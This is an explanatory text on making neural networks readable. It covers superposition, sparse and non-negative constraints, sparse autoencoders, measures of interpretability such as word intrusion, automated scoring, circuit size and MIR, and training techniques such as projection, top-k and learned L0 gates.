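# Constraining the layers of a neural network to make it readable

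## Why the inside of a network is hard to read, and what a constraint changes

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Engineers can inspect every number, but this usually explains little because there are too many of them and a single one seldom stands for anything a person could name. One response is to train the network under a rule that limits the numbers, for instance that most of its connections must be zero or that none may be negative, in the hope that the remaining parts will make sense one at a time. The idea goes back to models of vision and methods of data analysis from the 1990s, and is now part of interpretability, the field that studies what networks learn and why they behave as they do.

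### What a layer computes

A neural network is made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, which sets how strongly that input affects the result. It sums the products, adds another adjustable number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function called the nonlinearity. A common nonlinearity is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

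Take a neuron with weights 2 and −4 and a bias of 1. For the inputs 3 and 1 the sum is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the activation is 3. For the inputs 1 and 1 the sum is −1, and ReLU makes the activation 0. For a whole layer the same calculation reads

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights with one row per neuron, b the list of biases and h the list of activations, which the next layer takes as its inputs.

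Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Any readability in the trained network is a by-product, because an ordinary loss measures only predictions. Two networks that predict equally well get the same loss, even if a person can follow only one of them.

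### One neuron, two features

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that is useful to the network, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. Their working definition is a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network. A network becomes hard to read when it is too small for each feature to have its own neuron.

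The smallest case has two features and one neuron. The first feature is 1 when a text mentions a city and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for dates. The neuron has weights 1 and −1 and no ReLU, so it stores the first feature minus the second. To recover the features, the next layer multiplies the stored number by 1 for the city and by −1 for the date, then applies ReLU to each result.

| City, date | Stored number | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
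|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first two rows come out right, but in the third both features vanish. Whether sharing a neuron lowers the loss therefore depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each occurs in 5% of texts, independently of the other. Out of 400 texts, about 20 contain a date and only one contains both a date and a city. A neuron reserved for cities would miss all 20 dates, while the shared neuron fails on one text. The shared neuron has the lower loss, so gradient descent tends towards it, and someone who examines it later finds that it responds strongly to two unrelated things.

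A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a language-model neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. It adds that such a mixture does not necessarily mean training has failed.

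With more neurons, a network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Researchers call this superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposed pairs, like the city and the date above. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more than two, because nothing removed the stray negative values.

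Larger layers have far more room for this. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes networks with far fewer features active at one time than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than combinations in which they can occur. The activations for different features roughly add up. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activations for the third picture were close to the sum of those for the first two.

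It is less certain how much of this applies to large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but such neurons do not prove it, because the survey cites work from 2024 in which they arose even though the layer had enough neurons for every feature. If that is common, widening a layer will not fix the problem by itself, and something else has to discourage features from sharing neurons.

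### When a single neuron is worth reading

An individual neuron may not mean anything on its own. Suppose one layer passes two numbers, a and b, to the next with no nonlinearity in between. If we replace them with a + b and a − b and change the next layer's weights to undo the mixing, the network's output stays the same on every input, but the first position now holds a blend of a and b. Because the two versions behave identically, we have no reason to expect meaning in a single position rather than in a mixture of positions.

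ReLU changes this, because it acts on each neuron separately. With a = 1 and b = −1, it returns 1 and 0. If we mix the values first, apply ReLU and then undo the mixing, we get 1 and −1, so the result now depends on the individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for layers of this kind. Their standard counterexample is the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind current chatbots. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output, and no operation singles out any position in it. A privileged basis is necessary for readable neurons but not sufficient, since ReLU layers can still contain polysemantic neurons. It encourages features to line up with neurons, while superposition works against this. A constraint is meant to shift the balance towards alignment.

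### Where the constraints came from

Neither of the two main precursors was developed for modern networks. The first is sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) to try to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They described 16-by-16-pixel patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns, and minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns.

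One of the penalties they tried is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, now known as the L1 penalty. It favours sparse descriptions because two patterns used at strength 0.71 each have the same total energy as one pattern used at strength 1, but their penalty is 1.42 instead of 1. After about 400,000 patches, most of the learned patterns were localised, oriented edges much like those the cells respond to most strongly. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, had not produced such patterns.

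The second ancestor is non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of data as the product of two smaller tables and allows no negative entries in any of them. If each column of the data is a face, one smaller table holds basis images and the other holds how much of each basis image each face uses. Hoyer's *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002) recounts Lee and Seung's 1999 argument that basis images have to be pieces of the whole if they can only be added, but need not look like anything if they can cancel each other by subtraction. On face images, the method did find lips, noses and eyes.

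Hoyer combined non-negativity with sparseness, and a small experiment shows why. The data were 3-by-3-pixel images built from ten features, six single bars and four double bars. Non-negative factorization found the six single bars but never all ten features, however many components Hoyer allowed, because the single bars can already reproduce every image perfectly. Adding a penalty on activity let the method recover all ten, since using one double bar takes fewer active features than using two single bars. Non-negativity alone often produces sparse results too, but *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* describes this as a side effect whose degree the user cannot control.

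The combination also helped human readers. Klindt and colleagues report a 2012 study of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The vectors were computed from counts of which words occur together. People had to spot the word that did not belong in a group drawn from one entry of the vectors. Precision was 46% with an ordinary factorization and 92% with a non-negative, sparse one.

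Researchers then applied these constraints to the layers of networks. In *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2016) trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer, and discouraged negative weights in both layers. On handwritten digits, its hidden neurons came to respond to strokes and dots. Chorowski and Zurada had earlier trained a network with only non-negative weights, which also learned recognisable parts of digits, though the constraint slightly reduced its accuracy.

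### Kinds of constraint

Two choices describe most of what researchers have tried since: where the limit applies, and what it demands.

| | On the weights | On the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | With non-negative inputs, a connection can only raise the next neuron's sum | No neuron outputs a negative number, which ReLU already ensures |
| Sparse | Most connections are exactly zero on every input | Only a few neurons of a layer are non-zero on any one input |
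| Binary | Each connection takes one of two values, such as present or absent | Each neuron is either on or off |

Weights stay fixed once training ends, so a person can draw a sparse set of connections once and use the drawing for every input. Activations change with each input, and so does the short list of active neurons. Sparse weights don't guarantee sparse activations, or the reverse. For example, a layer with very few connections may still have all its neurons active at once.

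Constraints also differ in how strictly they hold. A hard constraint always holds, because the layer or the training step enforces it exactly. A penalty is a term in the loss that discourages violations without ruling them out. Hoyer's method uses both. It sets any negative values in the basis images to zero after every gradient step, but it encourages sparsity only through a penalty on activity. The size of that penalty determines how much reconstruction error the method accepts to get a sparser description.

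Hosseini-Asl and colleagues used a penalty to encourage non-negativity. Their loss adds 0.0015 times w² for each negative weight w and nothing for a positive one. A weight of −0.5 thus adds less than 0.0004, and it will persist if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than that. Their trained networks had weaker negative weights than an ordinary autoencoder, but some remained. Anyone reading such a network therefore has to check for negative weights, which a hard constraint would rule out.

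### Constraining a network or analysing a finished one

The main alternative leaves the network as it is and looks for a better description of its activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a direct descendant of sparse coding. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, recorded the activations x of a finished language model and trained a second, small network on them:

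$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The list c is the new description. It is usually longer than x (twice as long in the main comparison), and the L1 penalty keeps most of its entries at zero. Each entry multiplies one learned direction, a row of M, and the sum of the results should reproduce x. If the model stores its features in superposition, the hope is that each feature gets its own entry.

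Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each entry in words, then scored how well the description predicted the entry's activity. The entries scored well above the network's own coordinates in early layers, but this advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared by the last layer. The coordinates were a weak baseline because the comparison used the residual stream, where nothing ties meaning to single coordinates. Scores also varied a good deal between entries. Among the first five in one dictionary, an entry for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

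The main advantage of a sparse autoencoder is that it works on an existing network, so nobody has to retrain the model or accept worse predictions from it. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists published sets of autoencoders for models as large as Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 family. The weakness is that researchers study a second model that only approximates the first. The survey also reports that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features, which makes it hard to regard any one set as the features of the network.

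Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020) take this objection further in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*. They argue that every separate explanatory model is flawed, because one that matched the original perfectly would be the original. This goes too far, since an approximate account can still be useful if somebody measures its error and tests it by intervening on the network. But their argument does show the advantage of a constraint, which is that a person can read the weights and activations that produce the output rather than a reconstruction of them. The disadvantage is that someone has to train the network under the constraint, and it may predict less well. Some recent work combines the two approaches. Barez and colleagues describe language models fine-tuned around a sparse autoencoder until their activations actually are sparse sums of its directions.

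Kim and colleagues compared the two sorts of network on 1,000 line and bar graphs. One was an ordinary convolutional autoencoder, which slides small filters across the image. The other had built-in sparsity, with neurons that suppress one another when they match the same part of the picture. Both had 128 filters. To represent one patch of a graph, the ordinary network used all 128, and the sparse one used five. That leaves far fewer filters to interpret, but the count alone cannot establish that each of the five stands for one thing. Kim and colleagues judged that by eye.

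## Choosing a measure of readability before training

Kim and colleagues decided by eye whether each filter stood for a single thing, and another viewer might have disagreed. A measure of readability replaces that judgement with a procedure others can repeat. It is best to pick one before training, because the available measures count different things, and a researcher who tries several afterwards will probably find one that favors the constrained network.

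### Why accuracy cannot stand in

Prediction accuracy is a poor measure of readability, although it is readily available from training. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed this with topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. They trained three kinds on newspaper and encyclopedia articles and tested how well each predicted the words of new documents. The kind that usually predicted best produced the topics that people found hardest to understand.

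Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell's 2012 paper *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* compared non-negative, sparse word vectors with ordinary ones. According to Klindt and colleagues, the two kinds did about equally well at predicting brain-scan signals and people's behaviour in experiments. Only the human test showed a clear difference, with precision of 92.33% for the non-negative, sparse vectors and 46.33% for the ordinary ones. The two prediction tasks alone would have suggested that the constraints had no effect.

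Reconstruction error has the same weakness. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), every sparse autoencoder trained on an image model reconstructed the model's activations well, but the features were still fairly hard to interpret by all the other measures.

### Word intrusion

The human test in Murphy and colleagues' study was word intrusion, which Chang and colleagues had devised for topics. It works as follows.

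1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words, for example violin, flute, cello, trumpet and harp.
2. Add an intruder, such as "senator". It must be improbable in this topic but probable in some other one, so that nobody can spot it just because it is rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask several people which one does not belong. Chang and colleagues gave each task to eight paid online workers.
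4. Calculate the precision, which is the share of people who picked the intruder. If seven of the eight choose "senator", it is 0.875. Guessing would give about 0.17.

With word vectors, one entry of the vector replaces the topic, and the words with the largest values in that entry replace the most probable words. A neuron and the words that activate it most can serve the same roles.

The choice of intruder affects the result. Chang and colleagues suspect that their best predictive model did badly on the test partly because it allows topics to be correlated, so an intruder may have come from a closely related topic. The test also covers only the strongest responses, so a neuron passes if its top five words are all instruments, even if it responds weakly to a dozen unrelated things.

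*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests the entries of sparse autoencoders at both weak and strong activations. People see five short passages, four that activate an entry and one intruder that does not, and try to pick out the intruder. The four come from the same tenth of the entry's range of activations. People found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest, compared with 20% for guessing. Testing only the strongest examples would have overstated how readable these entries are.

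### Automated scoring

A large network has too many neurons for people to test each one. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced study of image networks, paid $720 to check 1,000 pairs of a neuron and a description. The small language model in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) has roughly 41,000 neurons, so checking one description for each would cost about $30,000 at that price. Korznikov and colleagues therefore used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. It reads the passages that activate a neuron most and writes a description. It then uses only that description to sort 20 new passages, ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not, so guessing scores 0.5.

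One of their neurons is active on loud noises. Suppose the judge describes it as "loud noises" and then accepts eight of the ten active passages and one of the ten silent ones. It has sorted 8 + 9 = 17 of the 20 passages correctly, for a score of 0.85. If the description were so vague that it fit every passage, the judge would accept all 20 and score 0.5.

Suppose the neuron responds to loud noises in half of its active passages and to birthdays in the other half, while the description mentions only noises. A perfect judge accepts five of the ten active passages and rejects all ten silent ones. It gets 15 out of 20 right, so a plainly polysemantic neuron scores 0.75. Twenty passages is also a small sample, since coin flips would get 13 or more right about 13% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues average over 100 randomly chosen neurons, which is much more reliable than the score of any one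 neuron.

A low score can come from a poor description rather than an unreadable neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* found that descriptions written only from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly tend to be too specific and miss its weaker responses. Paulo and Belrose left descriptions out of their test because the choice of prompt and examples can change the score even when the neuron stays the same.

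The judge's task also varies between studies. In "detection", the judge decides whether a passage activates the neuron anywhere, and in "fuzzing", whether certain marked words do. In "simulation", it predicts the strength of the activation at every word, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths. Cunningham and colleagues scored their dictionary entries by simulation, and one scored −0.11, which is possible because correlations can be negative. A score of 0.55 is barely above chance for detection but fairly good for simulation.

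### Do automated scores agree with people?

Human and model scores generally agree when people and models perform the same task. Paulo and Belrose gave their intruder test to both people and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 across 56 entries. The people usually did better than the models. On a slightly different measure of correlation, a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the people less than Claude did (0.64 against 0.84). However, the human raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and on a smaller set Claude's correlation with one of two raters was only 0.69.

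Two other studies compared automated scores with human ratings. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of descriptions for 40 features without seeing the automated scores. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the automated ones on 38 features, and the other's matched on 37. *Beyond Top Activations* used paid crowd workers. The correlations were lower than in automated scoring, but the five methods of describing neurons ranked in the same order. Automated scores therefore seem safer for ranking methods than for judging a particular neuron.

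A score that agrees with people's judgments may still not show that a description is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In positive examples, the software marks only the strongly active words, but in negative examples it marks as many words as are active, even weakly, in an average positive example. Negative examples therefore have more marked words, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that counts the marks without reading the description was right 96.9% of the time when it was told how many marks the negative examples have. Language models that had read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

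This doesn't mean that the judges were counting marks. When Chen gave positives and negatives the same distribution of marks, the rule did no better than chance, but the one original judge that could be rerun scored almost the same as before. The study showed that 0.84 on such a test is weak evidence by itself, because a much simpler rule beats it, but it did not show that published rankings are wrong. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every judge's score. Chen also repeats the scoring with the descriptions shuffled among features, which should remove the judge's advantage. Tests that show passages without marks avoid this flaw.

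In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those from trained models. This is likely because text itself contains many regularities, so even a random combination of weights can respond to one particular word. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore reflect nothing the network learned, so the comparisons should include an untrained network.

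### Circuit size

A network of readable neurons may still be hard to follow if each prediction involves thousands of them. A circuit is the small set of neurons and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Its size roughly measures how much a person would have to read to understand that behaviour.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues used 20 small tasks on Python code, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that brings the loss down to 0.15, then counted its edges (non-zero weights). They reported the geometric mean over tasks, which keeps one large circuit from dominating the result. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

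Korznikov and colleagues counted neurons instead, adding them until the circuit alone assigned the predicted word at least 95% of the probability that the full network did. Their circuit sizes cannot be compared with those of Gao and colleagues. The sizes in both studies also depend on the threshold and on how thorough the search is, because an imperfect search leaves unnecessary parts in the circuit.

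To test a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it, which is called ablation. Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, and mean ablation fixes it at its average. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on ordinary text and 6 inside quotations, and the next layer subtracts 5 to recover the signal. If a tenth of all text is quotation, the neuron's average is 5.1. Mean ablation leaves the next layer with a constant 0.1, so the network loses little besides the signal. Zero ablation leaves it with −5, a value that never occurred in training, which damages the network and makes the neuron look far more important than it is.

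Mean ablation can err in the other direction, because the rest of the network still receives the constant 5, which the circuit may need but which isn't counted as part of it. The choice matters less when activations are sparse. A neuron that outputs 3 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.03, so replacing its output with the mean is almost the same as replacing it with zero. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, and Korznikov and colleagues used zero ablation.

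Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", since a small circuit is no help if nobody can tell what its neurons do. They spent about a day on each of three circuits checking that they could explain it. Weight sparsity adds a further problem, because deleting most connections reduces the number of edges between any group of neurons, whether or not the neurons have become easier to understand. Anyone who constrains the weights therefore needs a second measure that the constraint affects less directly. One possibility is to score single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) sets a weight to zero, records what changes across a body of text, and calculates how much of that effect a proposed explanation accounts for.

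### Measures that need labels, and one that does not

For images with class labels, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use class consistency in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*. A neuron's class consistency is the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among them. If a neuron is active on 50 images and 40 of them show ships, its consistency is 0.8. The measure takes little compute, but it captures only the meanings that the labels cover. A neuron for wheels is easy to read but scores low, because cars, trucks and aeroplanes all have wheels. The measure also gives a perfect score of 1 to any neuron that is active on only one image.

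Measures of disentanglement compare neurons with the underlying factors of the data, such as the shape and colour of an object. They rely on mutual information, the amount by which knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about a factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) takes each factor in turn and subtracts the information in its second most informative neuron from that in its most informative one. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, introduced the mutual information ratio (MIR), which starts from the neurons. For each active neuron n, it calculates the share of the neuron's information that concerns its favourite factor. It then averages these shares and rescales the result so that 0 means no preference and 1 means that every neuron follows a single factor:

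$$r_n = \frac{\max_f I_{n,f}}{\sum_f I_{n,f}}, \qquad \text{MIR} = \frac{\bar{r} - 1/F}{1 - 1/F}$$

Here I is the mutual information between neuron n and factor f, and F is the number of factors. A layer with three neurons shows how much the two measures can differ.

| | Information about shape | Information about colour |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0.9 |

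Every neuron follows one factor, so the MIR is 1. The gap for colour is 0.9, but the gap for shape is 0 because two neurons follow it equally, so the MIG, which is the average gap, is only 0.45. MIR is the better measure here for someone who wants to read single neurons. But if neuron 3 also followed shape, the layer would no longer represent colour, and the MIR would still be 1 while the MIG would drop to 0.

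Whittington and colleagues note that MIR can be low even when disentanglement is nearly perfect, and they do not present it as a gold standard. With six factors, a neuron whose mutual information is 0.9 with one factor and 0.05 with each of the others scores only about 0.74 after rescaling.

Both measures require someone to know the true factors, which mostly limits them to artificial images. Wang and colleagues therefore used SEPIN@k on photographs. It estimates how much information each neuron carries about the input that no other neuron carries, and averages this over the top k neurons. It needs no labels, but it measures uniqueness rather than meaning. Two copies of a perfectly readable neuron both score zero, while a neuron that mixes features in a way nobody can name may score well. The choice of k also matters, since Wang and colleagues found a large advantage for their constraint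 among the top neurons and almost none when they counted all of them.

### Intelligible and faithful

All of these measures can be high for an explanation that is wrong about the network. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) adopts a distinction between intelligibility, which is how easily a person understands an explanation, and faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the network's inner workings. Suppose a network labels photographs as "ship" mainly because they contain water. The explanation "it detects hulls" is intelligible but unfaithful, and people who rate explanations by how sensible they sound may well prefer it to an accurate explanation.

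Two tests with people can expose the error when an explanation attributes a network's "ship" output to the hull but the output actually depends on the water. In forward simulation, participants read the explanation and predict the network's output on new inputs. Shown a ship in a dry dock, they would predict "ship" and be wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they say how an input must change for the output to change. They would suggest removing the hull, but the network would still output "ship" if the water remained. Pinto and Paquette consider both rigorous tests of faithfulness that also capture much of intelligibility.

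Forward simulation needs a control group. If a network is right on 95% of the inputs, people who ignore the explanation and give the correct answer will match it on 95% of them. The experimenter can give some participants no explanation, or choose more inputs on which the network makes mistakes. Intruder tests and automated scores address faithfulness less than forward simulation does. They show that people or models can recognise when a neuron is active, but they may miss its effect on the output, as Paulo and Belrose point out about scores based on descriptions.

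### What to compare with

A constrained network usually predicts somewhat worse than an unconstrained one of the same size, and it may be easier to read simply because it has learned less. A loss-matched baseline, which is an unconstrained network that predicts as well as the constrained one, controls for this difference. Gao and colleagues use such a baseline to compare circuit sizes.

Matching the loss often makes the two networks differ in width, because researchers widen a constrained network to recover lost accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues gave their sparse network eight times as many neurons per layer as the loss-matched baseline. The sparse network scored 0.866 on the sorting test, and the baseline scored 0.605. To account for the difference in width, they added a second baseline, an unconstrained network as wide as the sparse one, which scored 0.667. About a quarter of the sparse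 network's lead over the first baseline disappears when width is equal, so it would have been wrong to attribute the whole lead to sparsity.

Training also starts from random weights, so two runs with the same setup can differ in readability by chance. Wang and colleagues averaged over three runs, and Whittington and colleagues over five in most experiments. Korznikov and colleagues used a single random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, for all 35 networks they trained. Their confidence interval for the sparse network, 0.82 to 0.91, reflects the choice of which 100 neurons to sample but not how much the score would change if they trained the network again.

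## Enforcing a constraint during training

An ordinary gradient step can make a weight negative even when the constraint forbids it, so the training procedure needs another way to enforce the constraint. Most methods use one of five general techniques, which the table applies to the same four weights, (0.9, −0.4, 0.05, 0.3).

| Technique | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Sets negative weights to zero after each step | (0.9, 0, 0.05, 0.3) |
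| Reparameterization | Computes each weight from a free number, here through softplus | (1.24, 0.51, 0.72, 0.85) |
| Soft thresholding at 0.1 | Moves each weight 0.1 towards zero and stops there | (0.8, −0.3, 0, 0.2) |
| Top-k with k = 2 | Keeps the two largest weights by size | (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0) |
| Learned gates | Multiplies each weight by a gate, here 1, 1, 0 and 1 | (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0.3) |

All five also work on activations, with small changes.

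### Projection and reparameterization

Projection takes a normal gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For non-negative weights the update is

$$w \leftarrow \max(w - \eta g,\ 0)$$

where g is the gradient of the loss and η the step size. Han, Pundir and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Physics-Consistent Material Behavior from Dynamic Displacements*, train a model of elastic materials this way, because some of its weights must be non-negative for the predicted material to be stable.

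A weight at zero still receives its full gradient, so the next upward step makes it positive again. Training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes the gradients noisy. Siahkoohi (2026), in *A lift for input-convex neural net training*, points out that this noise keeps moving weights to zero and back, so the set of weights at zero never settles. A connection may therefore be missing from the finished network only because training stopped at that step. Such a weight would have been tiny anyway, so the noise affects the count of connections more than the predictions. Comparing a few copies of the network saved late in training will show which zeros are stable.

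Reparameterization trains an unconstrained number v and computes the weight from it as w = p(v), where p never returns a negative number. The gradient for v is the gradient for w multiplied by the slope of p. If p is ReLU, that slope is zero for every negative v. The second weight in the example has v = −0.4, so the weight is zero, and it stays zero for the rest of training because v gets no gradient. *Neural Temporal Point Processes For Modelling Electronic Health Records* (2020) reports that this freezing harmed training.

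Softplus, log(1 + eᵛ), keeps a weight from stopping completely because its slope is always positive. It also never returns exactly zero, so all four weights in the table are positive. But its slope becomes very small as the weight approaches zero, so the weights closest to zero are the ones that get stuck. Siahkoohi puts the start of the nearly flat region at v = −2.94, where the slope and the weight are both about 0.05. The slope reduces both the gradient that reaches v and the effect of v on the weight, so with plain gradient descent the weight there moves at about 0.05 × 0.05 = 1/400 of its normal speed.

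Researchers disagree about which function is best. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) compared ReLU with functions such as softplus, the exponential and the square, and got the best test accuracy from ReLU. Every v in that experiment started positive, so no weight was frozen at first. The 2020 paper on health records got its best results by raising any weight below 10⁻³⁰ to that value, which is close to projection. Siahkoohi frees stuck weights by adding to v the output of a small network that takes the current batch as input. This fitted the data better than plain softplus when weights had reached the flat region, but made no difference when almost none had. A readable network usually needs many weights at or near zero, so projection seems the safer default.

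Stopped gradients are easy to overlook because the loss can keep falling while the rest of the network adapts. They leave a group of weights that hardly change from one saved copy of the network to the next.

### The L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes

An L1 penalty of strength λ pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, regardless of its size. A penalty on squared weights pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small non-zero weights.

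Plain gradient descent still tends to miss zero under an L1 penalty. If the penalty moves weights by 0.1 per step, a weight of 0.05 jumps to −0.05 and then back again. Soft thresholding fixes this. It takes the gradient step for the rest of the loss first, and then applies

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(w)\,\max(|w| - \eta\lambda,\ 0)$$

so that a weight stops when it reaches zero. A ReLU layer can do something similar to activations. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) notes that ReLU with a bias acts as a soft threshold for positive values only. With a bias of −0.1, the four example numbers would become (0.8, 0, 0, 0.2).

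The side effect is shrinkage. Soft thresholding cuts 0.9 to 0.8, although nothing suggested that 0.9 was too large. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give a minimal example. An autoencoder has to reproduce the number 1 with a single activation f, and λ is 1. Its loss is

$$(1 - f)^2 + f$$

which is lowest at f = 1/2. The network outputs half the correct value, even though a perfect reconstruction was available.

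In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) measured the effect in small sparse autoencoders trained on artificial data. Bal fixed which neurons were active on each input, then adjusted only their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error. In the autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. In one trained with top-k, the average strength changed by only 0.05%.

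Shrinkage can mislead a reader who compares strengths. In the worked example, the first weight is three times the last before soft thresholding and four times the last afterwards, because subtracting 0.1 reduces small weights by a larger proportion. Scaling all the weights up by the same factor would not restore the ratio. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues add that the penalty affects which directions the autoencoder learns, which rescaling cannot correct. They use one part of the layer to determine which neurons are active and another to set their strengths, and they penalize only the first part. Each training update then takes about 50% more computation.

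### Keeping the k largest

Top-k selection avoids shrinkage because the selected entries keep their full values. It also lets the researcher set the number of non-zero entries directly, whereas an L1 penalty requires trying several values of λ. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted it for both reasons in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. When Bal compared autoencoders with about four active neurons per input, the top-k version recovered all 22 features that the underlying model represented well, while the L1 version recovered 77% of them.

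For weights, top-k is a form of projection, since it finds the nearest vector with at most k non-zero entries. Gao and colleagues apply it to every weight matrix of their weight-sparse transformers after each optimizer step. For activations, top-k is an operation inside the network that runs on every input. Korznikov and colleagues place it after ReLU. In the example, ReLU would remove the −0.4 first, so top-2 would instead return (0.9, 0, 0, 0.3).

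A fixed k keeps the same number of activations for every input, whether the input contains two features or twenty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead uses JumpReLU, a function that gives each neuron its own threshold, passes values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With all thresholds at 0.1, the example again becomes (0.9, 0, 0, 0.3), but another input could activate one neuron or all four.

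Weights removed by top-k selection have difficulty returning. After top-2 selection removes the 0.3, the next gradient step starts from zero, and the weight must exceed 0.4 in that one step or it is set to zero again. A weight removed by non-negative projection needs only a small positive step to return. Under top-k, the weights selected early therefore tend to stay selected, unless one shrinks enough to be replaced.

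### Learned gates

An L0 penalty charges the same amount for every non-zero weight, so it does not favour smaller values among those that remain. The obstacle is that the number of non-zero weights is a whole number. It does not change when a weight moves from 0.30 to 0.29, so its gradient gives no direction. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got round this by multiplying each weight by a random gate and training the probability that the gate is open. The gate z comes from a random number u between 0 and 1:

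$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts α separately for each gate, while β is fixed. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) uses β = 2/3 and the same stretched range, −0.1 to 1.1.

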